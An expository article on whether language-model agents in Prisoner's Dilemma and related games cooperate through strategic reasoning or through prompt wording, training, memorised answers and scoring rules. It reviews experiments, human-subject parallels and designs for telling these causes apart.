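# Do language-model agents cooperate because they reason, or because of prompts and rules?

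## Cooperation between language-model agents and why its cause is disputed

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that reads a text description of a situation and chooses actions over one or more rounds. It may also keep a memory or exchange messages with other agents. Since about 2023, economists and computer scientists have put these agents into games their fields use to study cooperation among people. Most of these games are social dilemmas, in which each player gains by not cooperating, but all do better if everyone cooperates than if none do. In many of the experiments, the agents cooperate anyway, and researchers disagree about why.

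On one account, the agents reason strategically, weighing the payoffs, the expected future and the partner's likely behaviour, so their choices change when these change. Other accounts attribute the cooperation to the wording of the prompt, the rules of the simulation, the way developers train chatbots, or a textbook game that the model has seen before. If an agent cooperates because the payoffs favour it, it should continue when the story around the game changes and stop when the payoffs turn against cooperation. If it cooperates because of one phrase in the prompt, it may stop when someone edits that phrase. The answer also matters for using models in place of human subjects, which *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* lists among the chief motives for this research.

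### What the agent receives and what it returns

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into the model and a "harness", the code around the model that builds the prompt, processes the answer and manages the state of the task. The model retains nothing from one call to the next. In a game of many rounds, the harness therefore copies the record of past play into each new prompt, and the agent's memory is whatever that text contains.

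*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) prints its prompt in full. A fixed part states that players A and B choose at the same time between "Cooperate" and "Defect" for 100 rounds, lists the points for each of the four combinations, and sets the goal of collecting as many points as possible "in the long run". A second part, updated every round, gives the moves and points of the most recent rounds, the running totals and the current round number. The last part specifies the answer format, which has a field for the action followed by a field for the reason. Since a model writes from left to right, the stated reason comes after the choice and cannot have guided it.

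Some experiments add a persona. *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023), for instance, tested whether GPT models play altruistically, cooperatively, competitively or selfishly when prompted to. Fontana and colleagues left personas out to see how the models behaved by default. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) left out any story around the payoffs as well. They called the two actions F and J and took a single token (a word or piece of a word) as the answer, so the model could not write anything out before it chose.

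Researchers use the agents' answers to calculate a cooperation rate, the share of choices in which an agent cooperates. The payoffs determine which action counts as cooperative, regardless of what the prompt calls it.

### The games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Four payoffs define it. T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects against a cooperator; R, the reward, to each of two cooperators; P, the punishment, to each of two defectors; and S, the sucker's payoff, to a cooperator whose partner defects. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. Fontana and colleagues used the classic values 5, 3, 1 and 0, which give one player these points:

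| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Player defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Game theorists call defection a dominant action because it earns more whatever the partner does. The partner faces the same payoffs, so if both players follow this reasoning, each earns 1 point when they could have earned 3 by cooperating.

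So in a single round, ordinary reasoning gives a player who wants only its own points no reason to cooperate. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) allow one exception, "meta-reasoning", in *CoopEval*, a benchmark of cooperation among language models. For example, an agent might cooperate because it supposes that its partner is a copy of the same model and will make the same choice.

Three other games recur in this literature. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The stag is worth more, so a hunter who expects the other to go for it has no incentive to hunt a hare instead. The difficulty is trusting the other hunter to go for the stag, and the game is not a social dilemma by the strict definition.

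The public goods game extends the Prisoner's Dilemma to a group. In the three-player version that Tewolde and colleagues used, each player either keeps one unit or puts it into a pot, and each unit in the pot returns half a unit to every player. A player who contributes therefore loses half a unit on balance, but if all three contribute, each ends with 1.5 units instead of the 1 unit each would have if nobody contributed.

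In a shared-resource game, several agents draw on a stock that regrows, such as the fish in a lake. How much they leave limits how much they can take later, and the stock can collapse if they take too much. An agent that takes more keeps the whole gain, but all the agents share the loss of regrowth.

### What repetition changes

When the same two players meet again, each can respond to the other's past behaviour, so a player who defects now may lose something later. The size of that loss depends on the horizon, meaning the number of rounds left or the chance of another round.

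A known last round undoes the effect, at least in theory. In that round nobody can punish anything, so a self-interested player defects. Both players can foresee this, which leaves the round before it without a future to protect, and the argument runs back to round one. If instead another round always follows with some probability δ, there is no last round to start from. Suppose both players use the strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until the partner defects once, then defect for ever. Cooperating throughout is worth

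R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

Defecting now brings the temptation once and the punishment ever after:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good when R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T − δ(T − P), and therefore

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. A defector gains 2 points today and loses 2 in every later round. At δ = 0.5 the players can expect one later round on average, so the gain equals the expected loss. Below the threshold, no threat can sustain steady cooperation between self-interested players, because permanent defection is the harshest punishment available. Above it, they can sustain cooperation, but two players who always defect still have no reason to change, since neither gains by cooperating alone. A high cooperation rate when δ is above 0.5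 is therefore consistent with strategic reasoning but is not evidence of it. A rate that changes as δ crosses the threshold would count as evidence.

### The results that began the dispute

The first experiments used models that developers have since replaced, and their findings disagreed even at the time. Akata and colleagues had language models play 144 two-player games for ten rounds each, then looked closely at the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0. In the journal version (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 opened with cooperation, but after its partner defected once, it defected for the rest of the game, even when the partner cooperated in every later round. The researchers shuffled the order of the options, renamed them, and switched the units between points, dollars and coins. Against the partner that defected once, joint cooperation stayed at or below 10 per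 cent in all but two of these combinations, both of which used coins.

In a ten-round game with a known end, this is close to what theory prescribes for a selfish player. But two further checks suggest that GPT-4 was not using backward induction. It did not change its play in the last round, and it did not respond to changes in the probability of continuation. It did respond to information about its partner, and went back to cooperating after the lone defection once the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes.

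Fontana and colleagues conclude that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than people and unusually forgiving. Akata and colleagues do not report that models cooperate more than people. Fontana and colleagues tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 in games of 100 rounds, repeating each game 100 times. The opponent was a program that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, which they set at values from 0 to 1. Llama 2 almost never cooperated when that probability was 0.4 or less, and switched quickly to cooperation once it passed about 0.6 or 0.7. GPT-3.5 cooperated 20 to 40 per cent of the time against hostile opponents, and its cooperation rate rose more gradually. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30 per cent of the time against every opponent except the one that always cooperated, with which it cooperated nearly all the time.

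These curves are hard to interpret as strategy because the opponent was a program that played at random, so it could not reward cooperation or punish defection. If it cooperates with probability α, defecting earns an average of 1 + 4α points a round and cooperating earns 3α, so a player gives up an average of 1 + α points each time it cooperates. The models cooperated most where doing so gave up the most points. They did not know that the opponent was random, and an agent that thinks its partner is reciprocating might sensibly cooperate for a while, but this explanation becomes less convincing over 100 rounds.

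Another of Fontana and colleagues' findings is harder to explain by reasoning. Against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 learned to defect within five to ten rounds. It kept defecting when the prompt included only the last ten rounds. When the prompt included the full history of the game, however, its cooperation soon rose again and reached 100 per cent after round 50, even though the longer record contained more evidence that the opponent always defected. The other two models did not show this effect.

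The comparison with people is less direct than the title of Fontana and colleagues' paper suggests, because their human benchmark came from earlier laboratory studies in which people played other people and often did not know when the game would end. *Playing games with GPT* (Brookins and DeBacker, 2024) reports a more direct comparison, in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in about 65 per cent of Prisoner's Dilemma games and human participants in 37 per cent. Human cooperation rates also vary between studies. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, 49 per cent of American participants and just over 40 per cent of Japanese participants cooperated with a human partner.

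More recent models often defect in single-round games. When Tewolde and colleagues told six models to maximise their own points, only the oldest, GPT-4o, still cooperated about half the time. GPT-5.2 was among the models that defected, but when Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had it play people in games without a fixed end, it opened cooperatively and rarely defected first. A model that reasons about future rounds would behave this way, although the two experiments also used different partners. Results from open models are evidence against such reasoning. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people cooperated considerably more with a fixed partner than with changing ones, while most of the open models it tested either cooperated at a high rate in both conditions or cooperated more when the partners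 changed.

### Six explanations for the same choice

Cooperation would be most predictable if it came from strategic reasoning, and some of the early behaviour fits this explanation. All three models that Fontana and colleagues tested cooperated less with partners that defected more. But a fixed habit of responding in kind would produce the same pattern, even if the models never weighed the payoffs.

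Cooperation might also come from training. Developers first train a model on a large body of text and then adjust it to users' expectations so that it gives socially acceptable answers, as Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues describe in *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025). A model made agreeable in this way might pick the friendlier option whatever the payoffs. Fontana and colleagues suspect something similar in Llama 2. They attribute its late return to cooperation partly to a preference for positive concepts and partly to trouble with long prompts. Not all tuned models behave this way, since Llama 3 was also tuned to follow instructions but was mostly uncooperative.

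A model may also simply do what the prompt asks. *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* calls it debatable whether a language model does anything more than react to the most recent prompt. On this reading, an altruistic persona produces cooperation, an order to maximise one's own points produces defection, and neither result reveals much about how the model would behave without those instructions. Even a seemingly neutral prompt may influence the choice. The phrase "in the long run" in Fontana and colleagues' instructions, for example, could be read as a hint to cooperate.

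Framing is the story, tone or role an experimenter uses to present a game without changing the game itself. Plaat and colleagues note that language models are quite sensitive to small differences in prompt wording, and words such as "Cooperate" and "Defect" are hardly neutral. Cooperation is a prompt artefact if it depends on a feature of the text that has no bearing on the payoffs, future interactions or the partner.

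A model may also cooperate or defect because it remembers the game's usual answer. The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 is among the most written-about games in social science, so a model may recognise it. Tewolde and colleagues found that their models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and suspect this is because the game is simple or prominent in training text. The textbook answer is to defect in a single round and to reciprocate in a repeated game, so a model that remembered both strategies would look like one that had worked them out.

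Finally, cooperation may be a rule artefact, meaning that an experiment's rules, interface or scoring produce it or leave no real alternative to it. Akata and colleagues dropped several smaller open models because they chose whichever option came first in more than 95 per cent of cases. If the cooperative action had always come first, these models would have scored as near-perfect cooperators. Scoring can also make an agent look more cooperative than it is. Fontana and colleagues count a player as "nice" in a game if it was not the first to defect, but no player can defect before an opponent that always defects, because that opponent defects in round one.

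Several of these explanations can fit the same observation. GPT-4 may have returned to cooperation after the remark about mistakes because it inferred something about its partner, because it followed a hint to forgive, or because it reproduced behavior from published experiments in which people forgave for the same reason.

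## How an experiment can separate reasoning from artefact

To tell these explanations apart, researchers deliberately change one feature of an experiment at a time, which is called a perturbation, and check whether the cooperation rate changes. A strategic reasoner should make the same choices when the experimenter edits only text that doesn't affect the payoffs, the future or the partner, and should choose differently when one of those three changes enough to matter.

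An experiment should test both whether an agent plays the same way when its prompt is reworded and whether it plays differently when the incentives change, because either check alone can mislead. An agent that always cooperates passes the first check, but it would cooperate even if cooperation helped nobody. An agent that reacts to every edit passes the second, but it might have changed its play just as much if the experimenter had written "coins" instead of "points". Results can be mixed, as in Akata and colleagues' experiments, where GPT-4 largely passed the first check but only part of the second because it ignored the probability of another round.

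### Measuring the two effects

Write p(w, g) for the cooperation rate of an agent that receives game g in wording w. The game includes the payoffs, the horizon and the partner, and the wording is everything else in the prompt. The wording effect is the average, over all games and all pairs of wordings w and w′, of

|p(w, g) − p(w′, g)|.

For the incentive effect, the experimenter picks pairs of games, g⁺ and g⁻, for which strategic reasoning predicts more cooperation in g⁺. The incentive effect is the average, over all wordings and all such pairs, of

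p(w, g⁺) − p(w, g⁻).

The wording effect uses absolute values because a shift in either direction counts, and opposite shifts would otherwise cancel. The incentive effect keeps its sign because the theory predicts a direction. If an agent's play changes at random when the numbers in the prompt change, its incentive effect will be near zero over enough pairs of games.

Even an agent that ignores wording will seem to respond to it, because each cooperation rate is estimated from a limited number of games. Suppose an agent cooperates half the time in a single-round game and the experimenter runs each prompt 50 times. Two batches with the same prompt will differ by about 8 percentage points on average. Experimenters therefore need to run two batches with one prompt and compare the wording effect with the difference between them.

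The agents and numbers in the table below are invented. The agents play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where self-interested players can sustain cooperation only if the probability δ of another round is at least 0.5. One wording describes a team project and the other a business deal. The rates are in per cent and the effects in percentage points.

| Invented agent | Team, δ = 0.8 | Business, δ = 0.8 | Team, δ = 0.2 | Business, δ = 0.2 | Wording effect | Incentive effect |
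|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 86 | 14 | 10 | 4 | 76 |
| B | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 95 | 55 | 55 | 15 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 40 | 40 |

Agent A behaves as strategic reasoning predicts. Agent B would look flawless in a study that varied only the wording. C and D have the same averages, but C's rate falls 40 points with the business wording and another 40 with the short horizon, while D follows the horizon in the business wording and ignores it in the team wording. Readers can't tell C from D if researchers publish only the averages, so researchers should publish all four rates.

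Even Agent A's record does not prove that it reasoned, because a model following the rule of thumb that long games favour cooperation would produce the same numbers without weighing payoffs. To test for this, the experimenter can hold δ at 0.6 and raise P, the payoff for mutual defection, from 1 to 2. The threshold (T − R) / (T − P) then rises from 0.5 to about 0.67, above δ, so self-interested players can no longer sustain cooperation even though the horizon is the same.

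### Kindness or confusion in human players

Economists faced a similar problem when studying people. In public goods games, people usually begin by contributing about half of what they hold, although a self-interested player would contribute nothing. They may contribute out of kindness or because they misunderstood the game.

In *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, Andreoni (1995) separated these explanations by removing the reason to be kind. He recruited 120 students, 40 for each of three conditions, who played ten rounds in groups of five. He reshuffled the groups every round so nobody could build a reputation. Each student divided 60 tokens between a private account, which paid one cent per token, and a public account, which paid every member of the group half a cent per token.

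In the Regular condition, students kept what they earned from the accounts. In the Rank condition, they received between 65 and 95 cents a round, depending on how their account earnings ranked within the group. Contributing nothing was still the best move, but the total payout was fixed, so contributions could no longer make the group richer. A third condition, RegRank, showed students their rank but paid them as in Regular, because knowing their rank might change their behaviour by itself.

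Students contributed 44 per cent of their tokens in Regular, 23 per cent in RegRank and 13 per cent in Rank. Andreoni counted anyone who contributed in Rank as confused, and used the additional contributors in RegRank to measure kindness. By this measure, an average of 43 per cent of cooperative choices were kind and 33 per cent were confused, while the rest could have been either. Confusion accounted for 81 per cent of cooperation in the first round but only 14 per cent in the last. The method misclassifies some students, such as one in Rank who started contributing everything halfway through to "give others a chance" but was counted as confused.

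In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Houser and Kurzban (2002) had some students play a game in which no other person could benefit from their contributions. Twenty students played in groups of four, and 32 others each played with three computers. The experimenters fixed the computers' contributions in advance, told the students they had done so, and announced the computers' total before each choice. Students playing with people contributed 52.8 per cent of their tokens, and those playing with computers contributed 28.6 per cent. The second figure is 54 per cent of the first, so Houser and Kurzban attribute that share of ordinary cooperation to confusion.

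Houser and Kurzban concede that some students may have contributed when playing with computers to avoid looking greedy, or because they did not believe the instructions. The human groups also stayed together for all ten rounds, so some of the cooperation that the researchers attribute to social motives may have been a self-interested attempt to encourage others to contribute.

*Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016) reports that 72 players divided into the same types with computers as with people, and that those who misunderstood the game cooperated more. In *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin, 2022), 845 people played once with humans and once with computers that contributed at random. Seventy-six per cent gave more when their human partners gave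 more, and 69 per cent did the same with computers. Only 7 per cent gave more when other people did but gave the computers nothing, as a fair-minded person who understood the game would. The researchers allow that an ingrained habit of cooperating might carry over to computers, but even then the contributions would not reveal a judgement about this particular game.

For language-model agents, the equivalent experiment removes whatever cooperation is supposed to achieve and checks whether the agent stops cooperating. The experimenter can tell the agent that its partner's moves are already fixed, or change the scoring so that contributions no longer raise the group's total. This is especially useful for an agent that values its partner's points, since it could weigh the payoffs carefully and still look like Agent B. Replacing a human partner with a computer changes less here, because the partner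 is often a program already and nobody collects the points.

People also react to wording when the payoffs stay the same. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The Name of the Game*, ran a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with American students and with Israeli pilots and their instructors, calling it either the "Wall Street Game" or the "Community Game". The name affected cooperation far more than the people predicting the players' behaviour had expected, and the players' reputations did not predict who would cooperate. O'Brien (2013), in *These 2 Words Will Make You More Selfish*, reports that cooperation among the students was 67 per cent in the Community Game and 33 per cent in the Wall Street Game.

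### Designs for language-model agents

The simplest perturbation is to paraphrase the instructions without changing any fact about the game. A reasoning agent should then behave as it did before. Paraphrasing this carefully is difficult, because a reasoning agent would be right to respond to an added phrase such as "in the long run".

Renaming replaces only the labels of the actions, for example with J and F. It removes the moral associations of "cooperate", but it also makes the textbook game harder to recognise, so either effect could explain a change in behaviour. Swapping the names, so that "Cooperate" labels the defecting move, makes the word's usual meaning conflict with the move's payoffs.

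An experiment that changes the payoffs should include a control that changes the numbers but not the incentives. For example, adding 10 to every payoff gives a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 15, 13, 11 and 10. The differences between payoffs stay the same, and the threshold for δ is still 0.5. If an agent's play changes as much after this edit as after a real change of incentives, the agent is probably reacting to the numbers themselves. Adding works better than multiplying, because larger stakes could give an imprecise player a good reason to choose more carefully.

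Ablation, or removing a component, can show whether cooperation depends on that component. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, separated information about a player's own earnings from information about the others' contributions. Experimenters usually show players both, so declining contributions could come from disappointed reciprocators or from confused players learning which choices earn more. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2017), in *Evidence for strategic cooperation in humans*, varied whether the rest of the group would see a player's choices and prevented players from learning anything else during the game. They found clear evidence that some people cooperate to influence others. In a language-model experiment, deleting a passage also shortens the prompt, so a fair control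 replaces the passage with irrelevant text of similar length.

A scripted partner is a program whose strategy the experimenter knows, so the experimenter can work out the best response to it. A useful experiment compares a program that reciprocates with one that replays a recorded sequence of moves whatever the agent does. The agent can face the same history in both cases, but only the reciprocating program gives it a reason to cooperate. The agent must be told which program it faces or have enough rounds to find out. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, people played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against robots. The paper reports that cognitive factors help explain why people cooperate too much when δ is low and too little when it is high. A small incentive effect can therefore result from a poor understanding of the game, even without an artefact.

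Comprehension checks aim to measure that understanding directly, but the result depends heavily on the question. In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) required participants to pass a quiz before starting, and found that they contributed more with humans than with computers. The researchers also asked participants which contribution would earn them the most, given what the others had contributed. By this measure, at most 4 per cent misunderstood the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that in one of the two studies, 74 per cent of participants wrongly answered a different question, which Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West had used. It asks whether the contribution that earns a player the most depends on what the others contribute.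 It does not, but participants may say it does if they think the others will see and copy their contribution within the same round.

Wang, Li and colleagues argue in *Reply to Strømland et al* that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation. But Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) report in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* that measured confusion changes substantially when the instructions describe the same game as taking from a common pot instead of giving to it.

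With a language model, the experimenter can ask the comprehension questions in a separate call so that they do not influence play. If the model answers wrongly, there is good reason to doubt that it cooperated because of reasoning. A right answer shows that the model can work out the payoffs, but it may not have done so when it chose.

### Rules and scoring that look like cooperation

In a public goods game where a self-interested player does best by contributing nothing, the only possible mistake is to contribute too much, so confusion looks like generosity, as Andreoni noted. Single-round Prisoner's Dilemmas have the same problem, because an agent that answers at random will cooperate half the time. A useful control is a version in which cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. An agent that weighs payoffs should almost always cooperate in that version, while the random agent will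 still cooperate half the time.

Option order can greatly inflate a model's cooperation rate. It could have done so for the models that Akata and colleagues dropped because they nearly always chose the first option. Alternating the order brings such a model's rate down to about 50 per cent, which is less misleading but makes its choices look random when they are very consistent. Researchers should therefore report the rate for each order.

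Some answers name no valid action, and the way the experimenter scores them can change the measured cooperation rate. Suppose an agent gives 100 answers, of which 48 are cooperative, 32 are defections and 20 are unreadable. The cooperation rate is 60 per cent if the experimenter drops the unreadable answers, 48 per cent if they count as defections and 68 per cent if they count as cooperation. In a fishing game, software that records an unreadable answer as a catch of zero would make a formatting failure look like restraint. If one wording produces more unreadable answers than another, this scoring can also make the wording appear to affect cooperation when the valid choices are the same.

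How players enter their answers can also affect what they choose. In part of their experiment, Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin filled in the answer boxes beforehand and let participants change the entries for free. When the boxes contained zeros, 30 per cent of participants gave the computers nothing. When they contained the maximum contribution, only one participant in 64 gave nothing. A sample answer in a prompt's formatting instructions could influence a language model in a similar way. In *Norm shifts under the strategy method*, Columbus and Böhm (2021) had people state in advance how they would respond to each possible move in the Prisoner's Dilemma. These responses were more selfish than the choices that people's beliefs about their partner would predict when both players chose at once.

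When the last round is known, averaging cooperation over the whole game can hide how an agent responds to it. An agent that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth has a cooperation rate of 90 per cent, and so, on average, does an agent that cooperates with a probability of 0.9 in every round. Only the first pattern suggests that the agent responded to the known end of the game, and researchers can tell the two apart by reporting each round separately. To compare horizons, they can also look at the opening move, which no earlier play can have affected.

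The same dependence on earlier play affects the statistics. Each new prompt contains the record of previous rounds, so one early defection can set off dozens more. Suppose that in ten runs of 100 rounds, seven settle into constant cooperation and three into constant defection. The cooperation rate is 70 per cent, with a standard error of about 14 points, because only the ten runs are independent. Treating all 1,000 rounds as independent would understate the standard error as about 1.4 points.

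In less extreme cases, the effective number of observations is the total number of rounds divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of rounds in a run and ρ is the correlation between rounds of the same run. With 1,000 rounds, m = 100 and ρ = 0.2, it is about 48. The run is therefore the right unit of analysis. Wording needs similar caution, because a thousand runs with two prompts still test only two wordings.

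### Why equilibrium play is a poor yardstick

Many studies score a model by whether it plays a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect. An agent will score perfectly if it has memorised this answer, or if it always picks the second option and defection is listed second. In the repeated game with a high enough δ, permanent defection and steady cooperation can both be equilibria, so the criterion rules out very little.

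Departing from equilibrium can also result from good reasoning. In one game, everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two thirds of the average wins. In equilibrium everyone names 0, but a player who names 0 against ordinary opponents usually loses, because most people do not reason that far. A player who understands this will name a higher number.

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, object that equilibrium assumes perfect rationality, which makes it circular as a test of rationality. They start instead from a model in which players choose better actions more often, but not always. If U(a) is the expected payoff of action a, a player chooses it with probability

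exp(λU(a)) / Σ exp(λU(b)),

where the sum covers every available action b. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows the player almost always takes the best action. Suppose λ is 1, the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the player expects the partner to cooperate half the time. Defecting is then worth 3 points and cooperating 1.5, so the player cooperates about 18 per cent of the time. If the temptation falls from 5 to 4, the rate rises to about 27 per cent. This player never settles on the equilibrium action, but its choices do follow the payoffs.

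Jia and colleagues add a measure of how many steps ahead a player reasons when it assumes that others reason fewer steps, and a separate parameter for the influence of the particular game. They tested 22 models on 13 games. The reasoning models o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 led on most games, and prompting other models to reason step by step helped only some of them. This measure is more informative than checking only whether a model plays the equilibrium. But it is based entirely on how often a model chooses each action, so a model that remembers the best response can score as highly as one that works it out.

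### Whether the contrast is a false one

The two-sided test compares the influence of the parts of the prompt that describe payoffs, horizon and partner with the influence of the rest. A language model learns about a game only through text, so in one sense everything it does is an effect of the prompt, and one could reject the distinction between reasoning and artefact on those grounds. This objection does not rule out the test, because the test does not require a cause outside the text.

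People are also sensitive to framing, and nobody concludes from this that they cannot reason. The students in the Wall Street experiment could presumably still compare payoffs after hearing the game's name. This is a good reason not to treat every wording effect as proof that reasoning is absent. It is a weaker defence of a particular model, because human sensitivity to framing may be partly confusion, as the results on giving and taking suggest. An agent can both weigh payoffs and respond to a story, and researchers can measure how much each affects its choices. If wording has a large effect and incentives have little, the choices are poor evidence of reasoning, whether they come from a person or a model.

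A frame may also carry real information. Someone who hears that a game is called the Community Game may expect the other player to cooperate, and in a repeated game that expectation is a sensible reason to cooperate too. Experimenters can deal with this by fixing the partner's behaviour and telling the agent what it will be, so that the name gives no further information about the partner. Ferraro and Vossler, cited by Fosgaard and Wengström, found that people playing with computers contributed less when the instructions called contributions "donations" instead of "investments". Expectations about other people's kindness cannot easily explain that difference. If the partner's behaviour has to remain unknown, experimenters can ask the agent to predict the partner's move and check whether the frame affects the agent's choice beyond its effect on the prediction.

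An agent that follows an instruction to cooperate may be reasoning about how to do it. This is more plausible when the instruction sets a goal, such as earning as much as possible for the group, than when it names an action. An experimenter can test for such reasoning by raising the temptation T from 5 to 10 while leaving R at 3 and S at 0. Two players who always cooperate then earn 3 points each per round, but two who take turns defecting average 5 each. An agent working out how to help the group should try to take turns, while one responding to the word "cooperate" should keep cooperating. If the agent does take turns, the instruction explains its aim, but the agent still had to find a way to achieve it.

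## Experiments that change the wording and keep the game

Lorè and Heydari (2024) ran an early large experiment of this kind on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2. In *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, they combined four two-player games with five social settings: a summit between two national leaders, a meeting between two chief executives, a conference of industry leaders on environmental rules, a discussion between colleagues who want the same promotion, and a conversation between friends looking for a compromise. Each model made 300 single-round choices in each of the 20 combinations.

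In all four games, T and R are both higher than P and S. The games differ in which payoff is larger within each pair:

| | P > S | S > P |
|---|---|---|
| T > R | Prisoner's Dilemma | Snowdrift |
| R > T | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Delight |

In Snowdrift, a player does best by doing the opposite of its partner. Prisoner's Delight can serve as a control, because cooperating earns more whatever the partner does.

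Lorè and Heydari compared pairs of cooperation rates with a z-test for two proportions. For rates p₁ and p₂, each from n runs and with average p, the statistic is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p)/n).

A value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level. With 300 runs and rates near 50 per cent, a difference of about 8 points reaches that level. All 300 runs used the same text, so the test covers only one wording of each setting.

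GPT-3.5 mostly defected in every game, even in Prisoner's Delight. In Lorè and Heydari's ranking, each of the five settings influenced its choices more than any of the four games did. GPT-4's choices depended more on the game than on the setting. In most settings it almost always cooperated in Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Delight and almost always defected in the other two games, but between friends it leaned towards cooperation, and the differences between games were no longer significant. LLaMA-2 played each of the four games differently in three of the settings, though its cooperation rate within a game also depended heavily on the setting.

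A much simpler rule, picking whichever action could earn the highest payoff, would produce GPT-4's seemingly strategic pattern. That payoff, 10 points, went to a lone defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift, and to two cooperators in the other games, so the rule would divide the games just as GPT-4 did. The settings also hint at what the partner will do, since a friend is more likely to cooperate than a rival. This can change the best choice in Stag Hunt and Snowdrift, but not in the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where defection is dominant.

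### One persona in three formats

Ye, Cao and colleagues changed much less text in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026). Their agents played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each agent had the persona of a strategic player who maximises long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit in the opponent's play. They wrote this persona as a short paragraph, a bulleted list or a two-column table, and ran each condition 30 times. In self-play, two copies of a model with the same persona played each other. In other runs, the model played four scripted opponents: one that copied its last move, one that played at random, one that always cooperated and one that always defected.

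In self-play, OpenAI's gpt-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for claude-haiku-4-5, 36 for gemini-2.5-flash and 1 for deepseek-v3.2. A fuller study from October, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), gives slightly different estimates and adds the table format. The figures below are percentage-point changes in the self-play cooperation rate.

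| Model | List instead of paragraph | Table instead of paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 |
| claude-haiku-4-5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| deepseek-v3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

Writing the persona as a list lowered gpt-5.2's cooperation from 98.2 to 23.0 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is 62 to 88 points). This one result refutes any general claim that gpt-5.2 cooperates with copies of itself in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, even if many other wordings produce cooperation. A researcher who happened to write the persona as a list would have concluded that it does not cooperate.

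gpt-5.2 may still have considered the payoffs. The prompt specifies ten rounds, so backward induction leads to defecting in every round, but two copies that always cooperate earn three times as much as two that always defect. A model could reach either policy by reasoning, and the experiment doesn't show whether gpt-5.2 did so under one format, both or neither.

Someone who tested only self-play would have judged the table and the paragraph interchangeable, because the two formats differed by about 1 point there. Averaged over the four scripted opponents, they differed by 59 points. Against the program that always cooperates, gpt-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the paragraph. Defecting against this program earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3, so gpt-5.2 must have defected in every round with the table and cooperated in every round with the paragraph.

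Against the program that always cooperates, gpt-5.2 defected from the first round. In self-play with the table, it cooperated about 97 per cent of the time, so it must usually have cooperated in the first round too. There was no history yet in either case, so the two prompts presumably differed in some other way, perhaps in how they described the other player.

This matters because Ye and colleagues compare the two settings to measure what interaction adds. For gpt-5.2, replacing the paragraph with the list changed cooperation by an average of 27 points against scripted opponents and 75 points in self-play. They call this difference amplification. Some amplification is expected because in self-play both players receive the list and one defection can provoke another. But if the prompts also differed between the settings, wording may explain part of the increase.

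### Moral language and the record of play

Ye and colleagues then kept the paragraph persona and rewrote the instructions for the game. A moralised version asked agents whether to "cooperate fairly" or "exploit" the other person. It raised gpt-5.2's self-play cooperation rate by 19.3 points over the standard instructions. The other three models' rates changed by between −9 and +2 points, and of those changes only deepseek-v3.2's 2.2-point increase was statistically significant.

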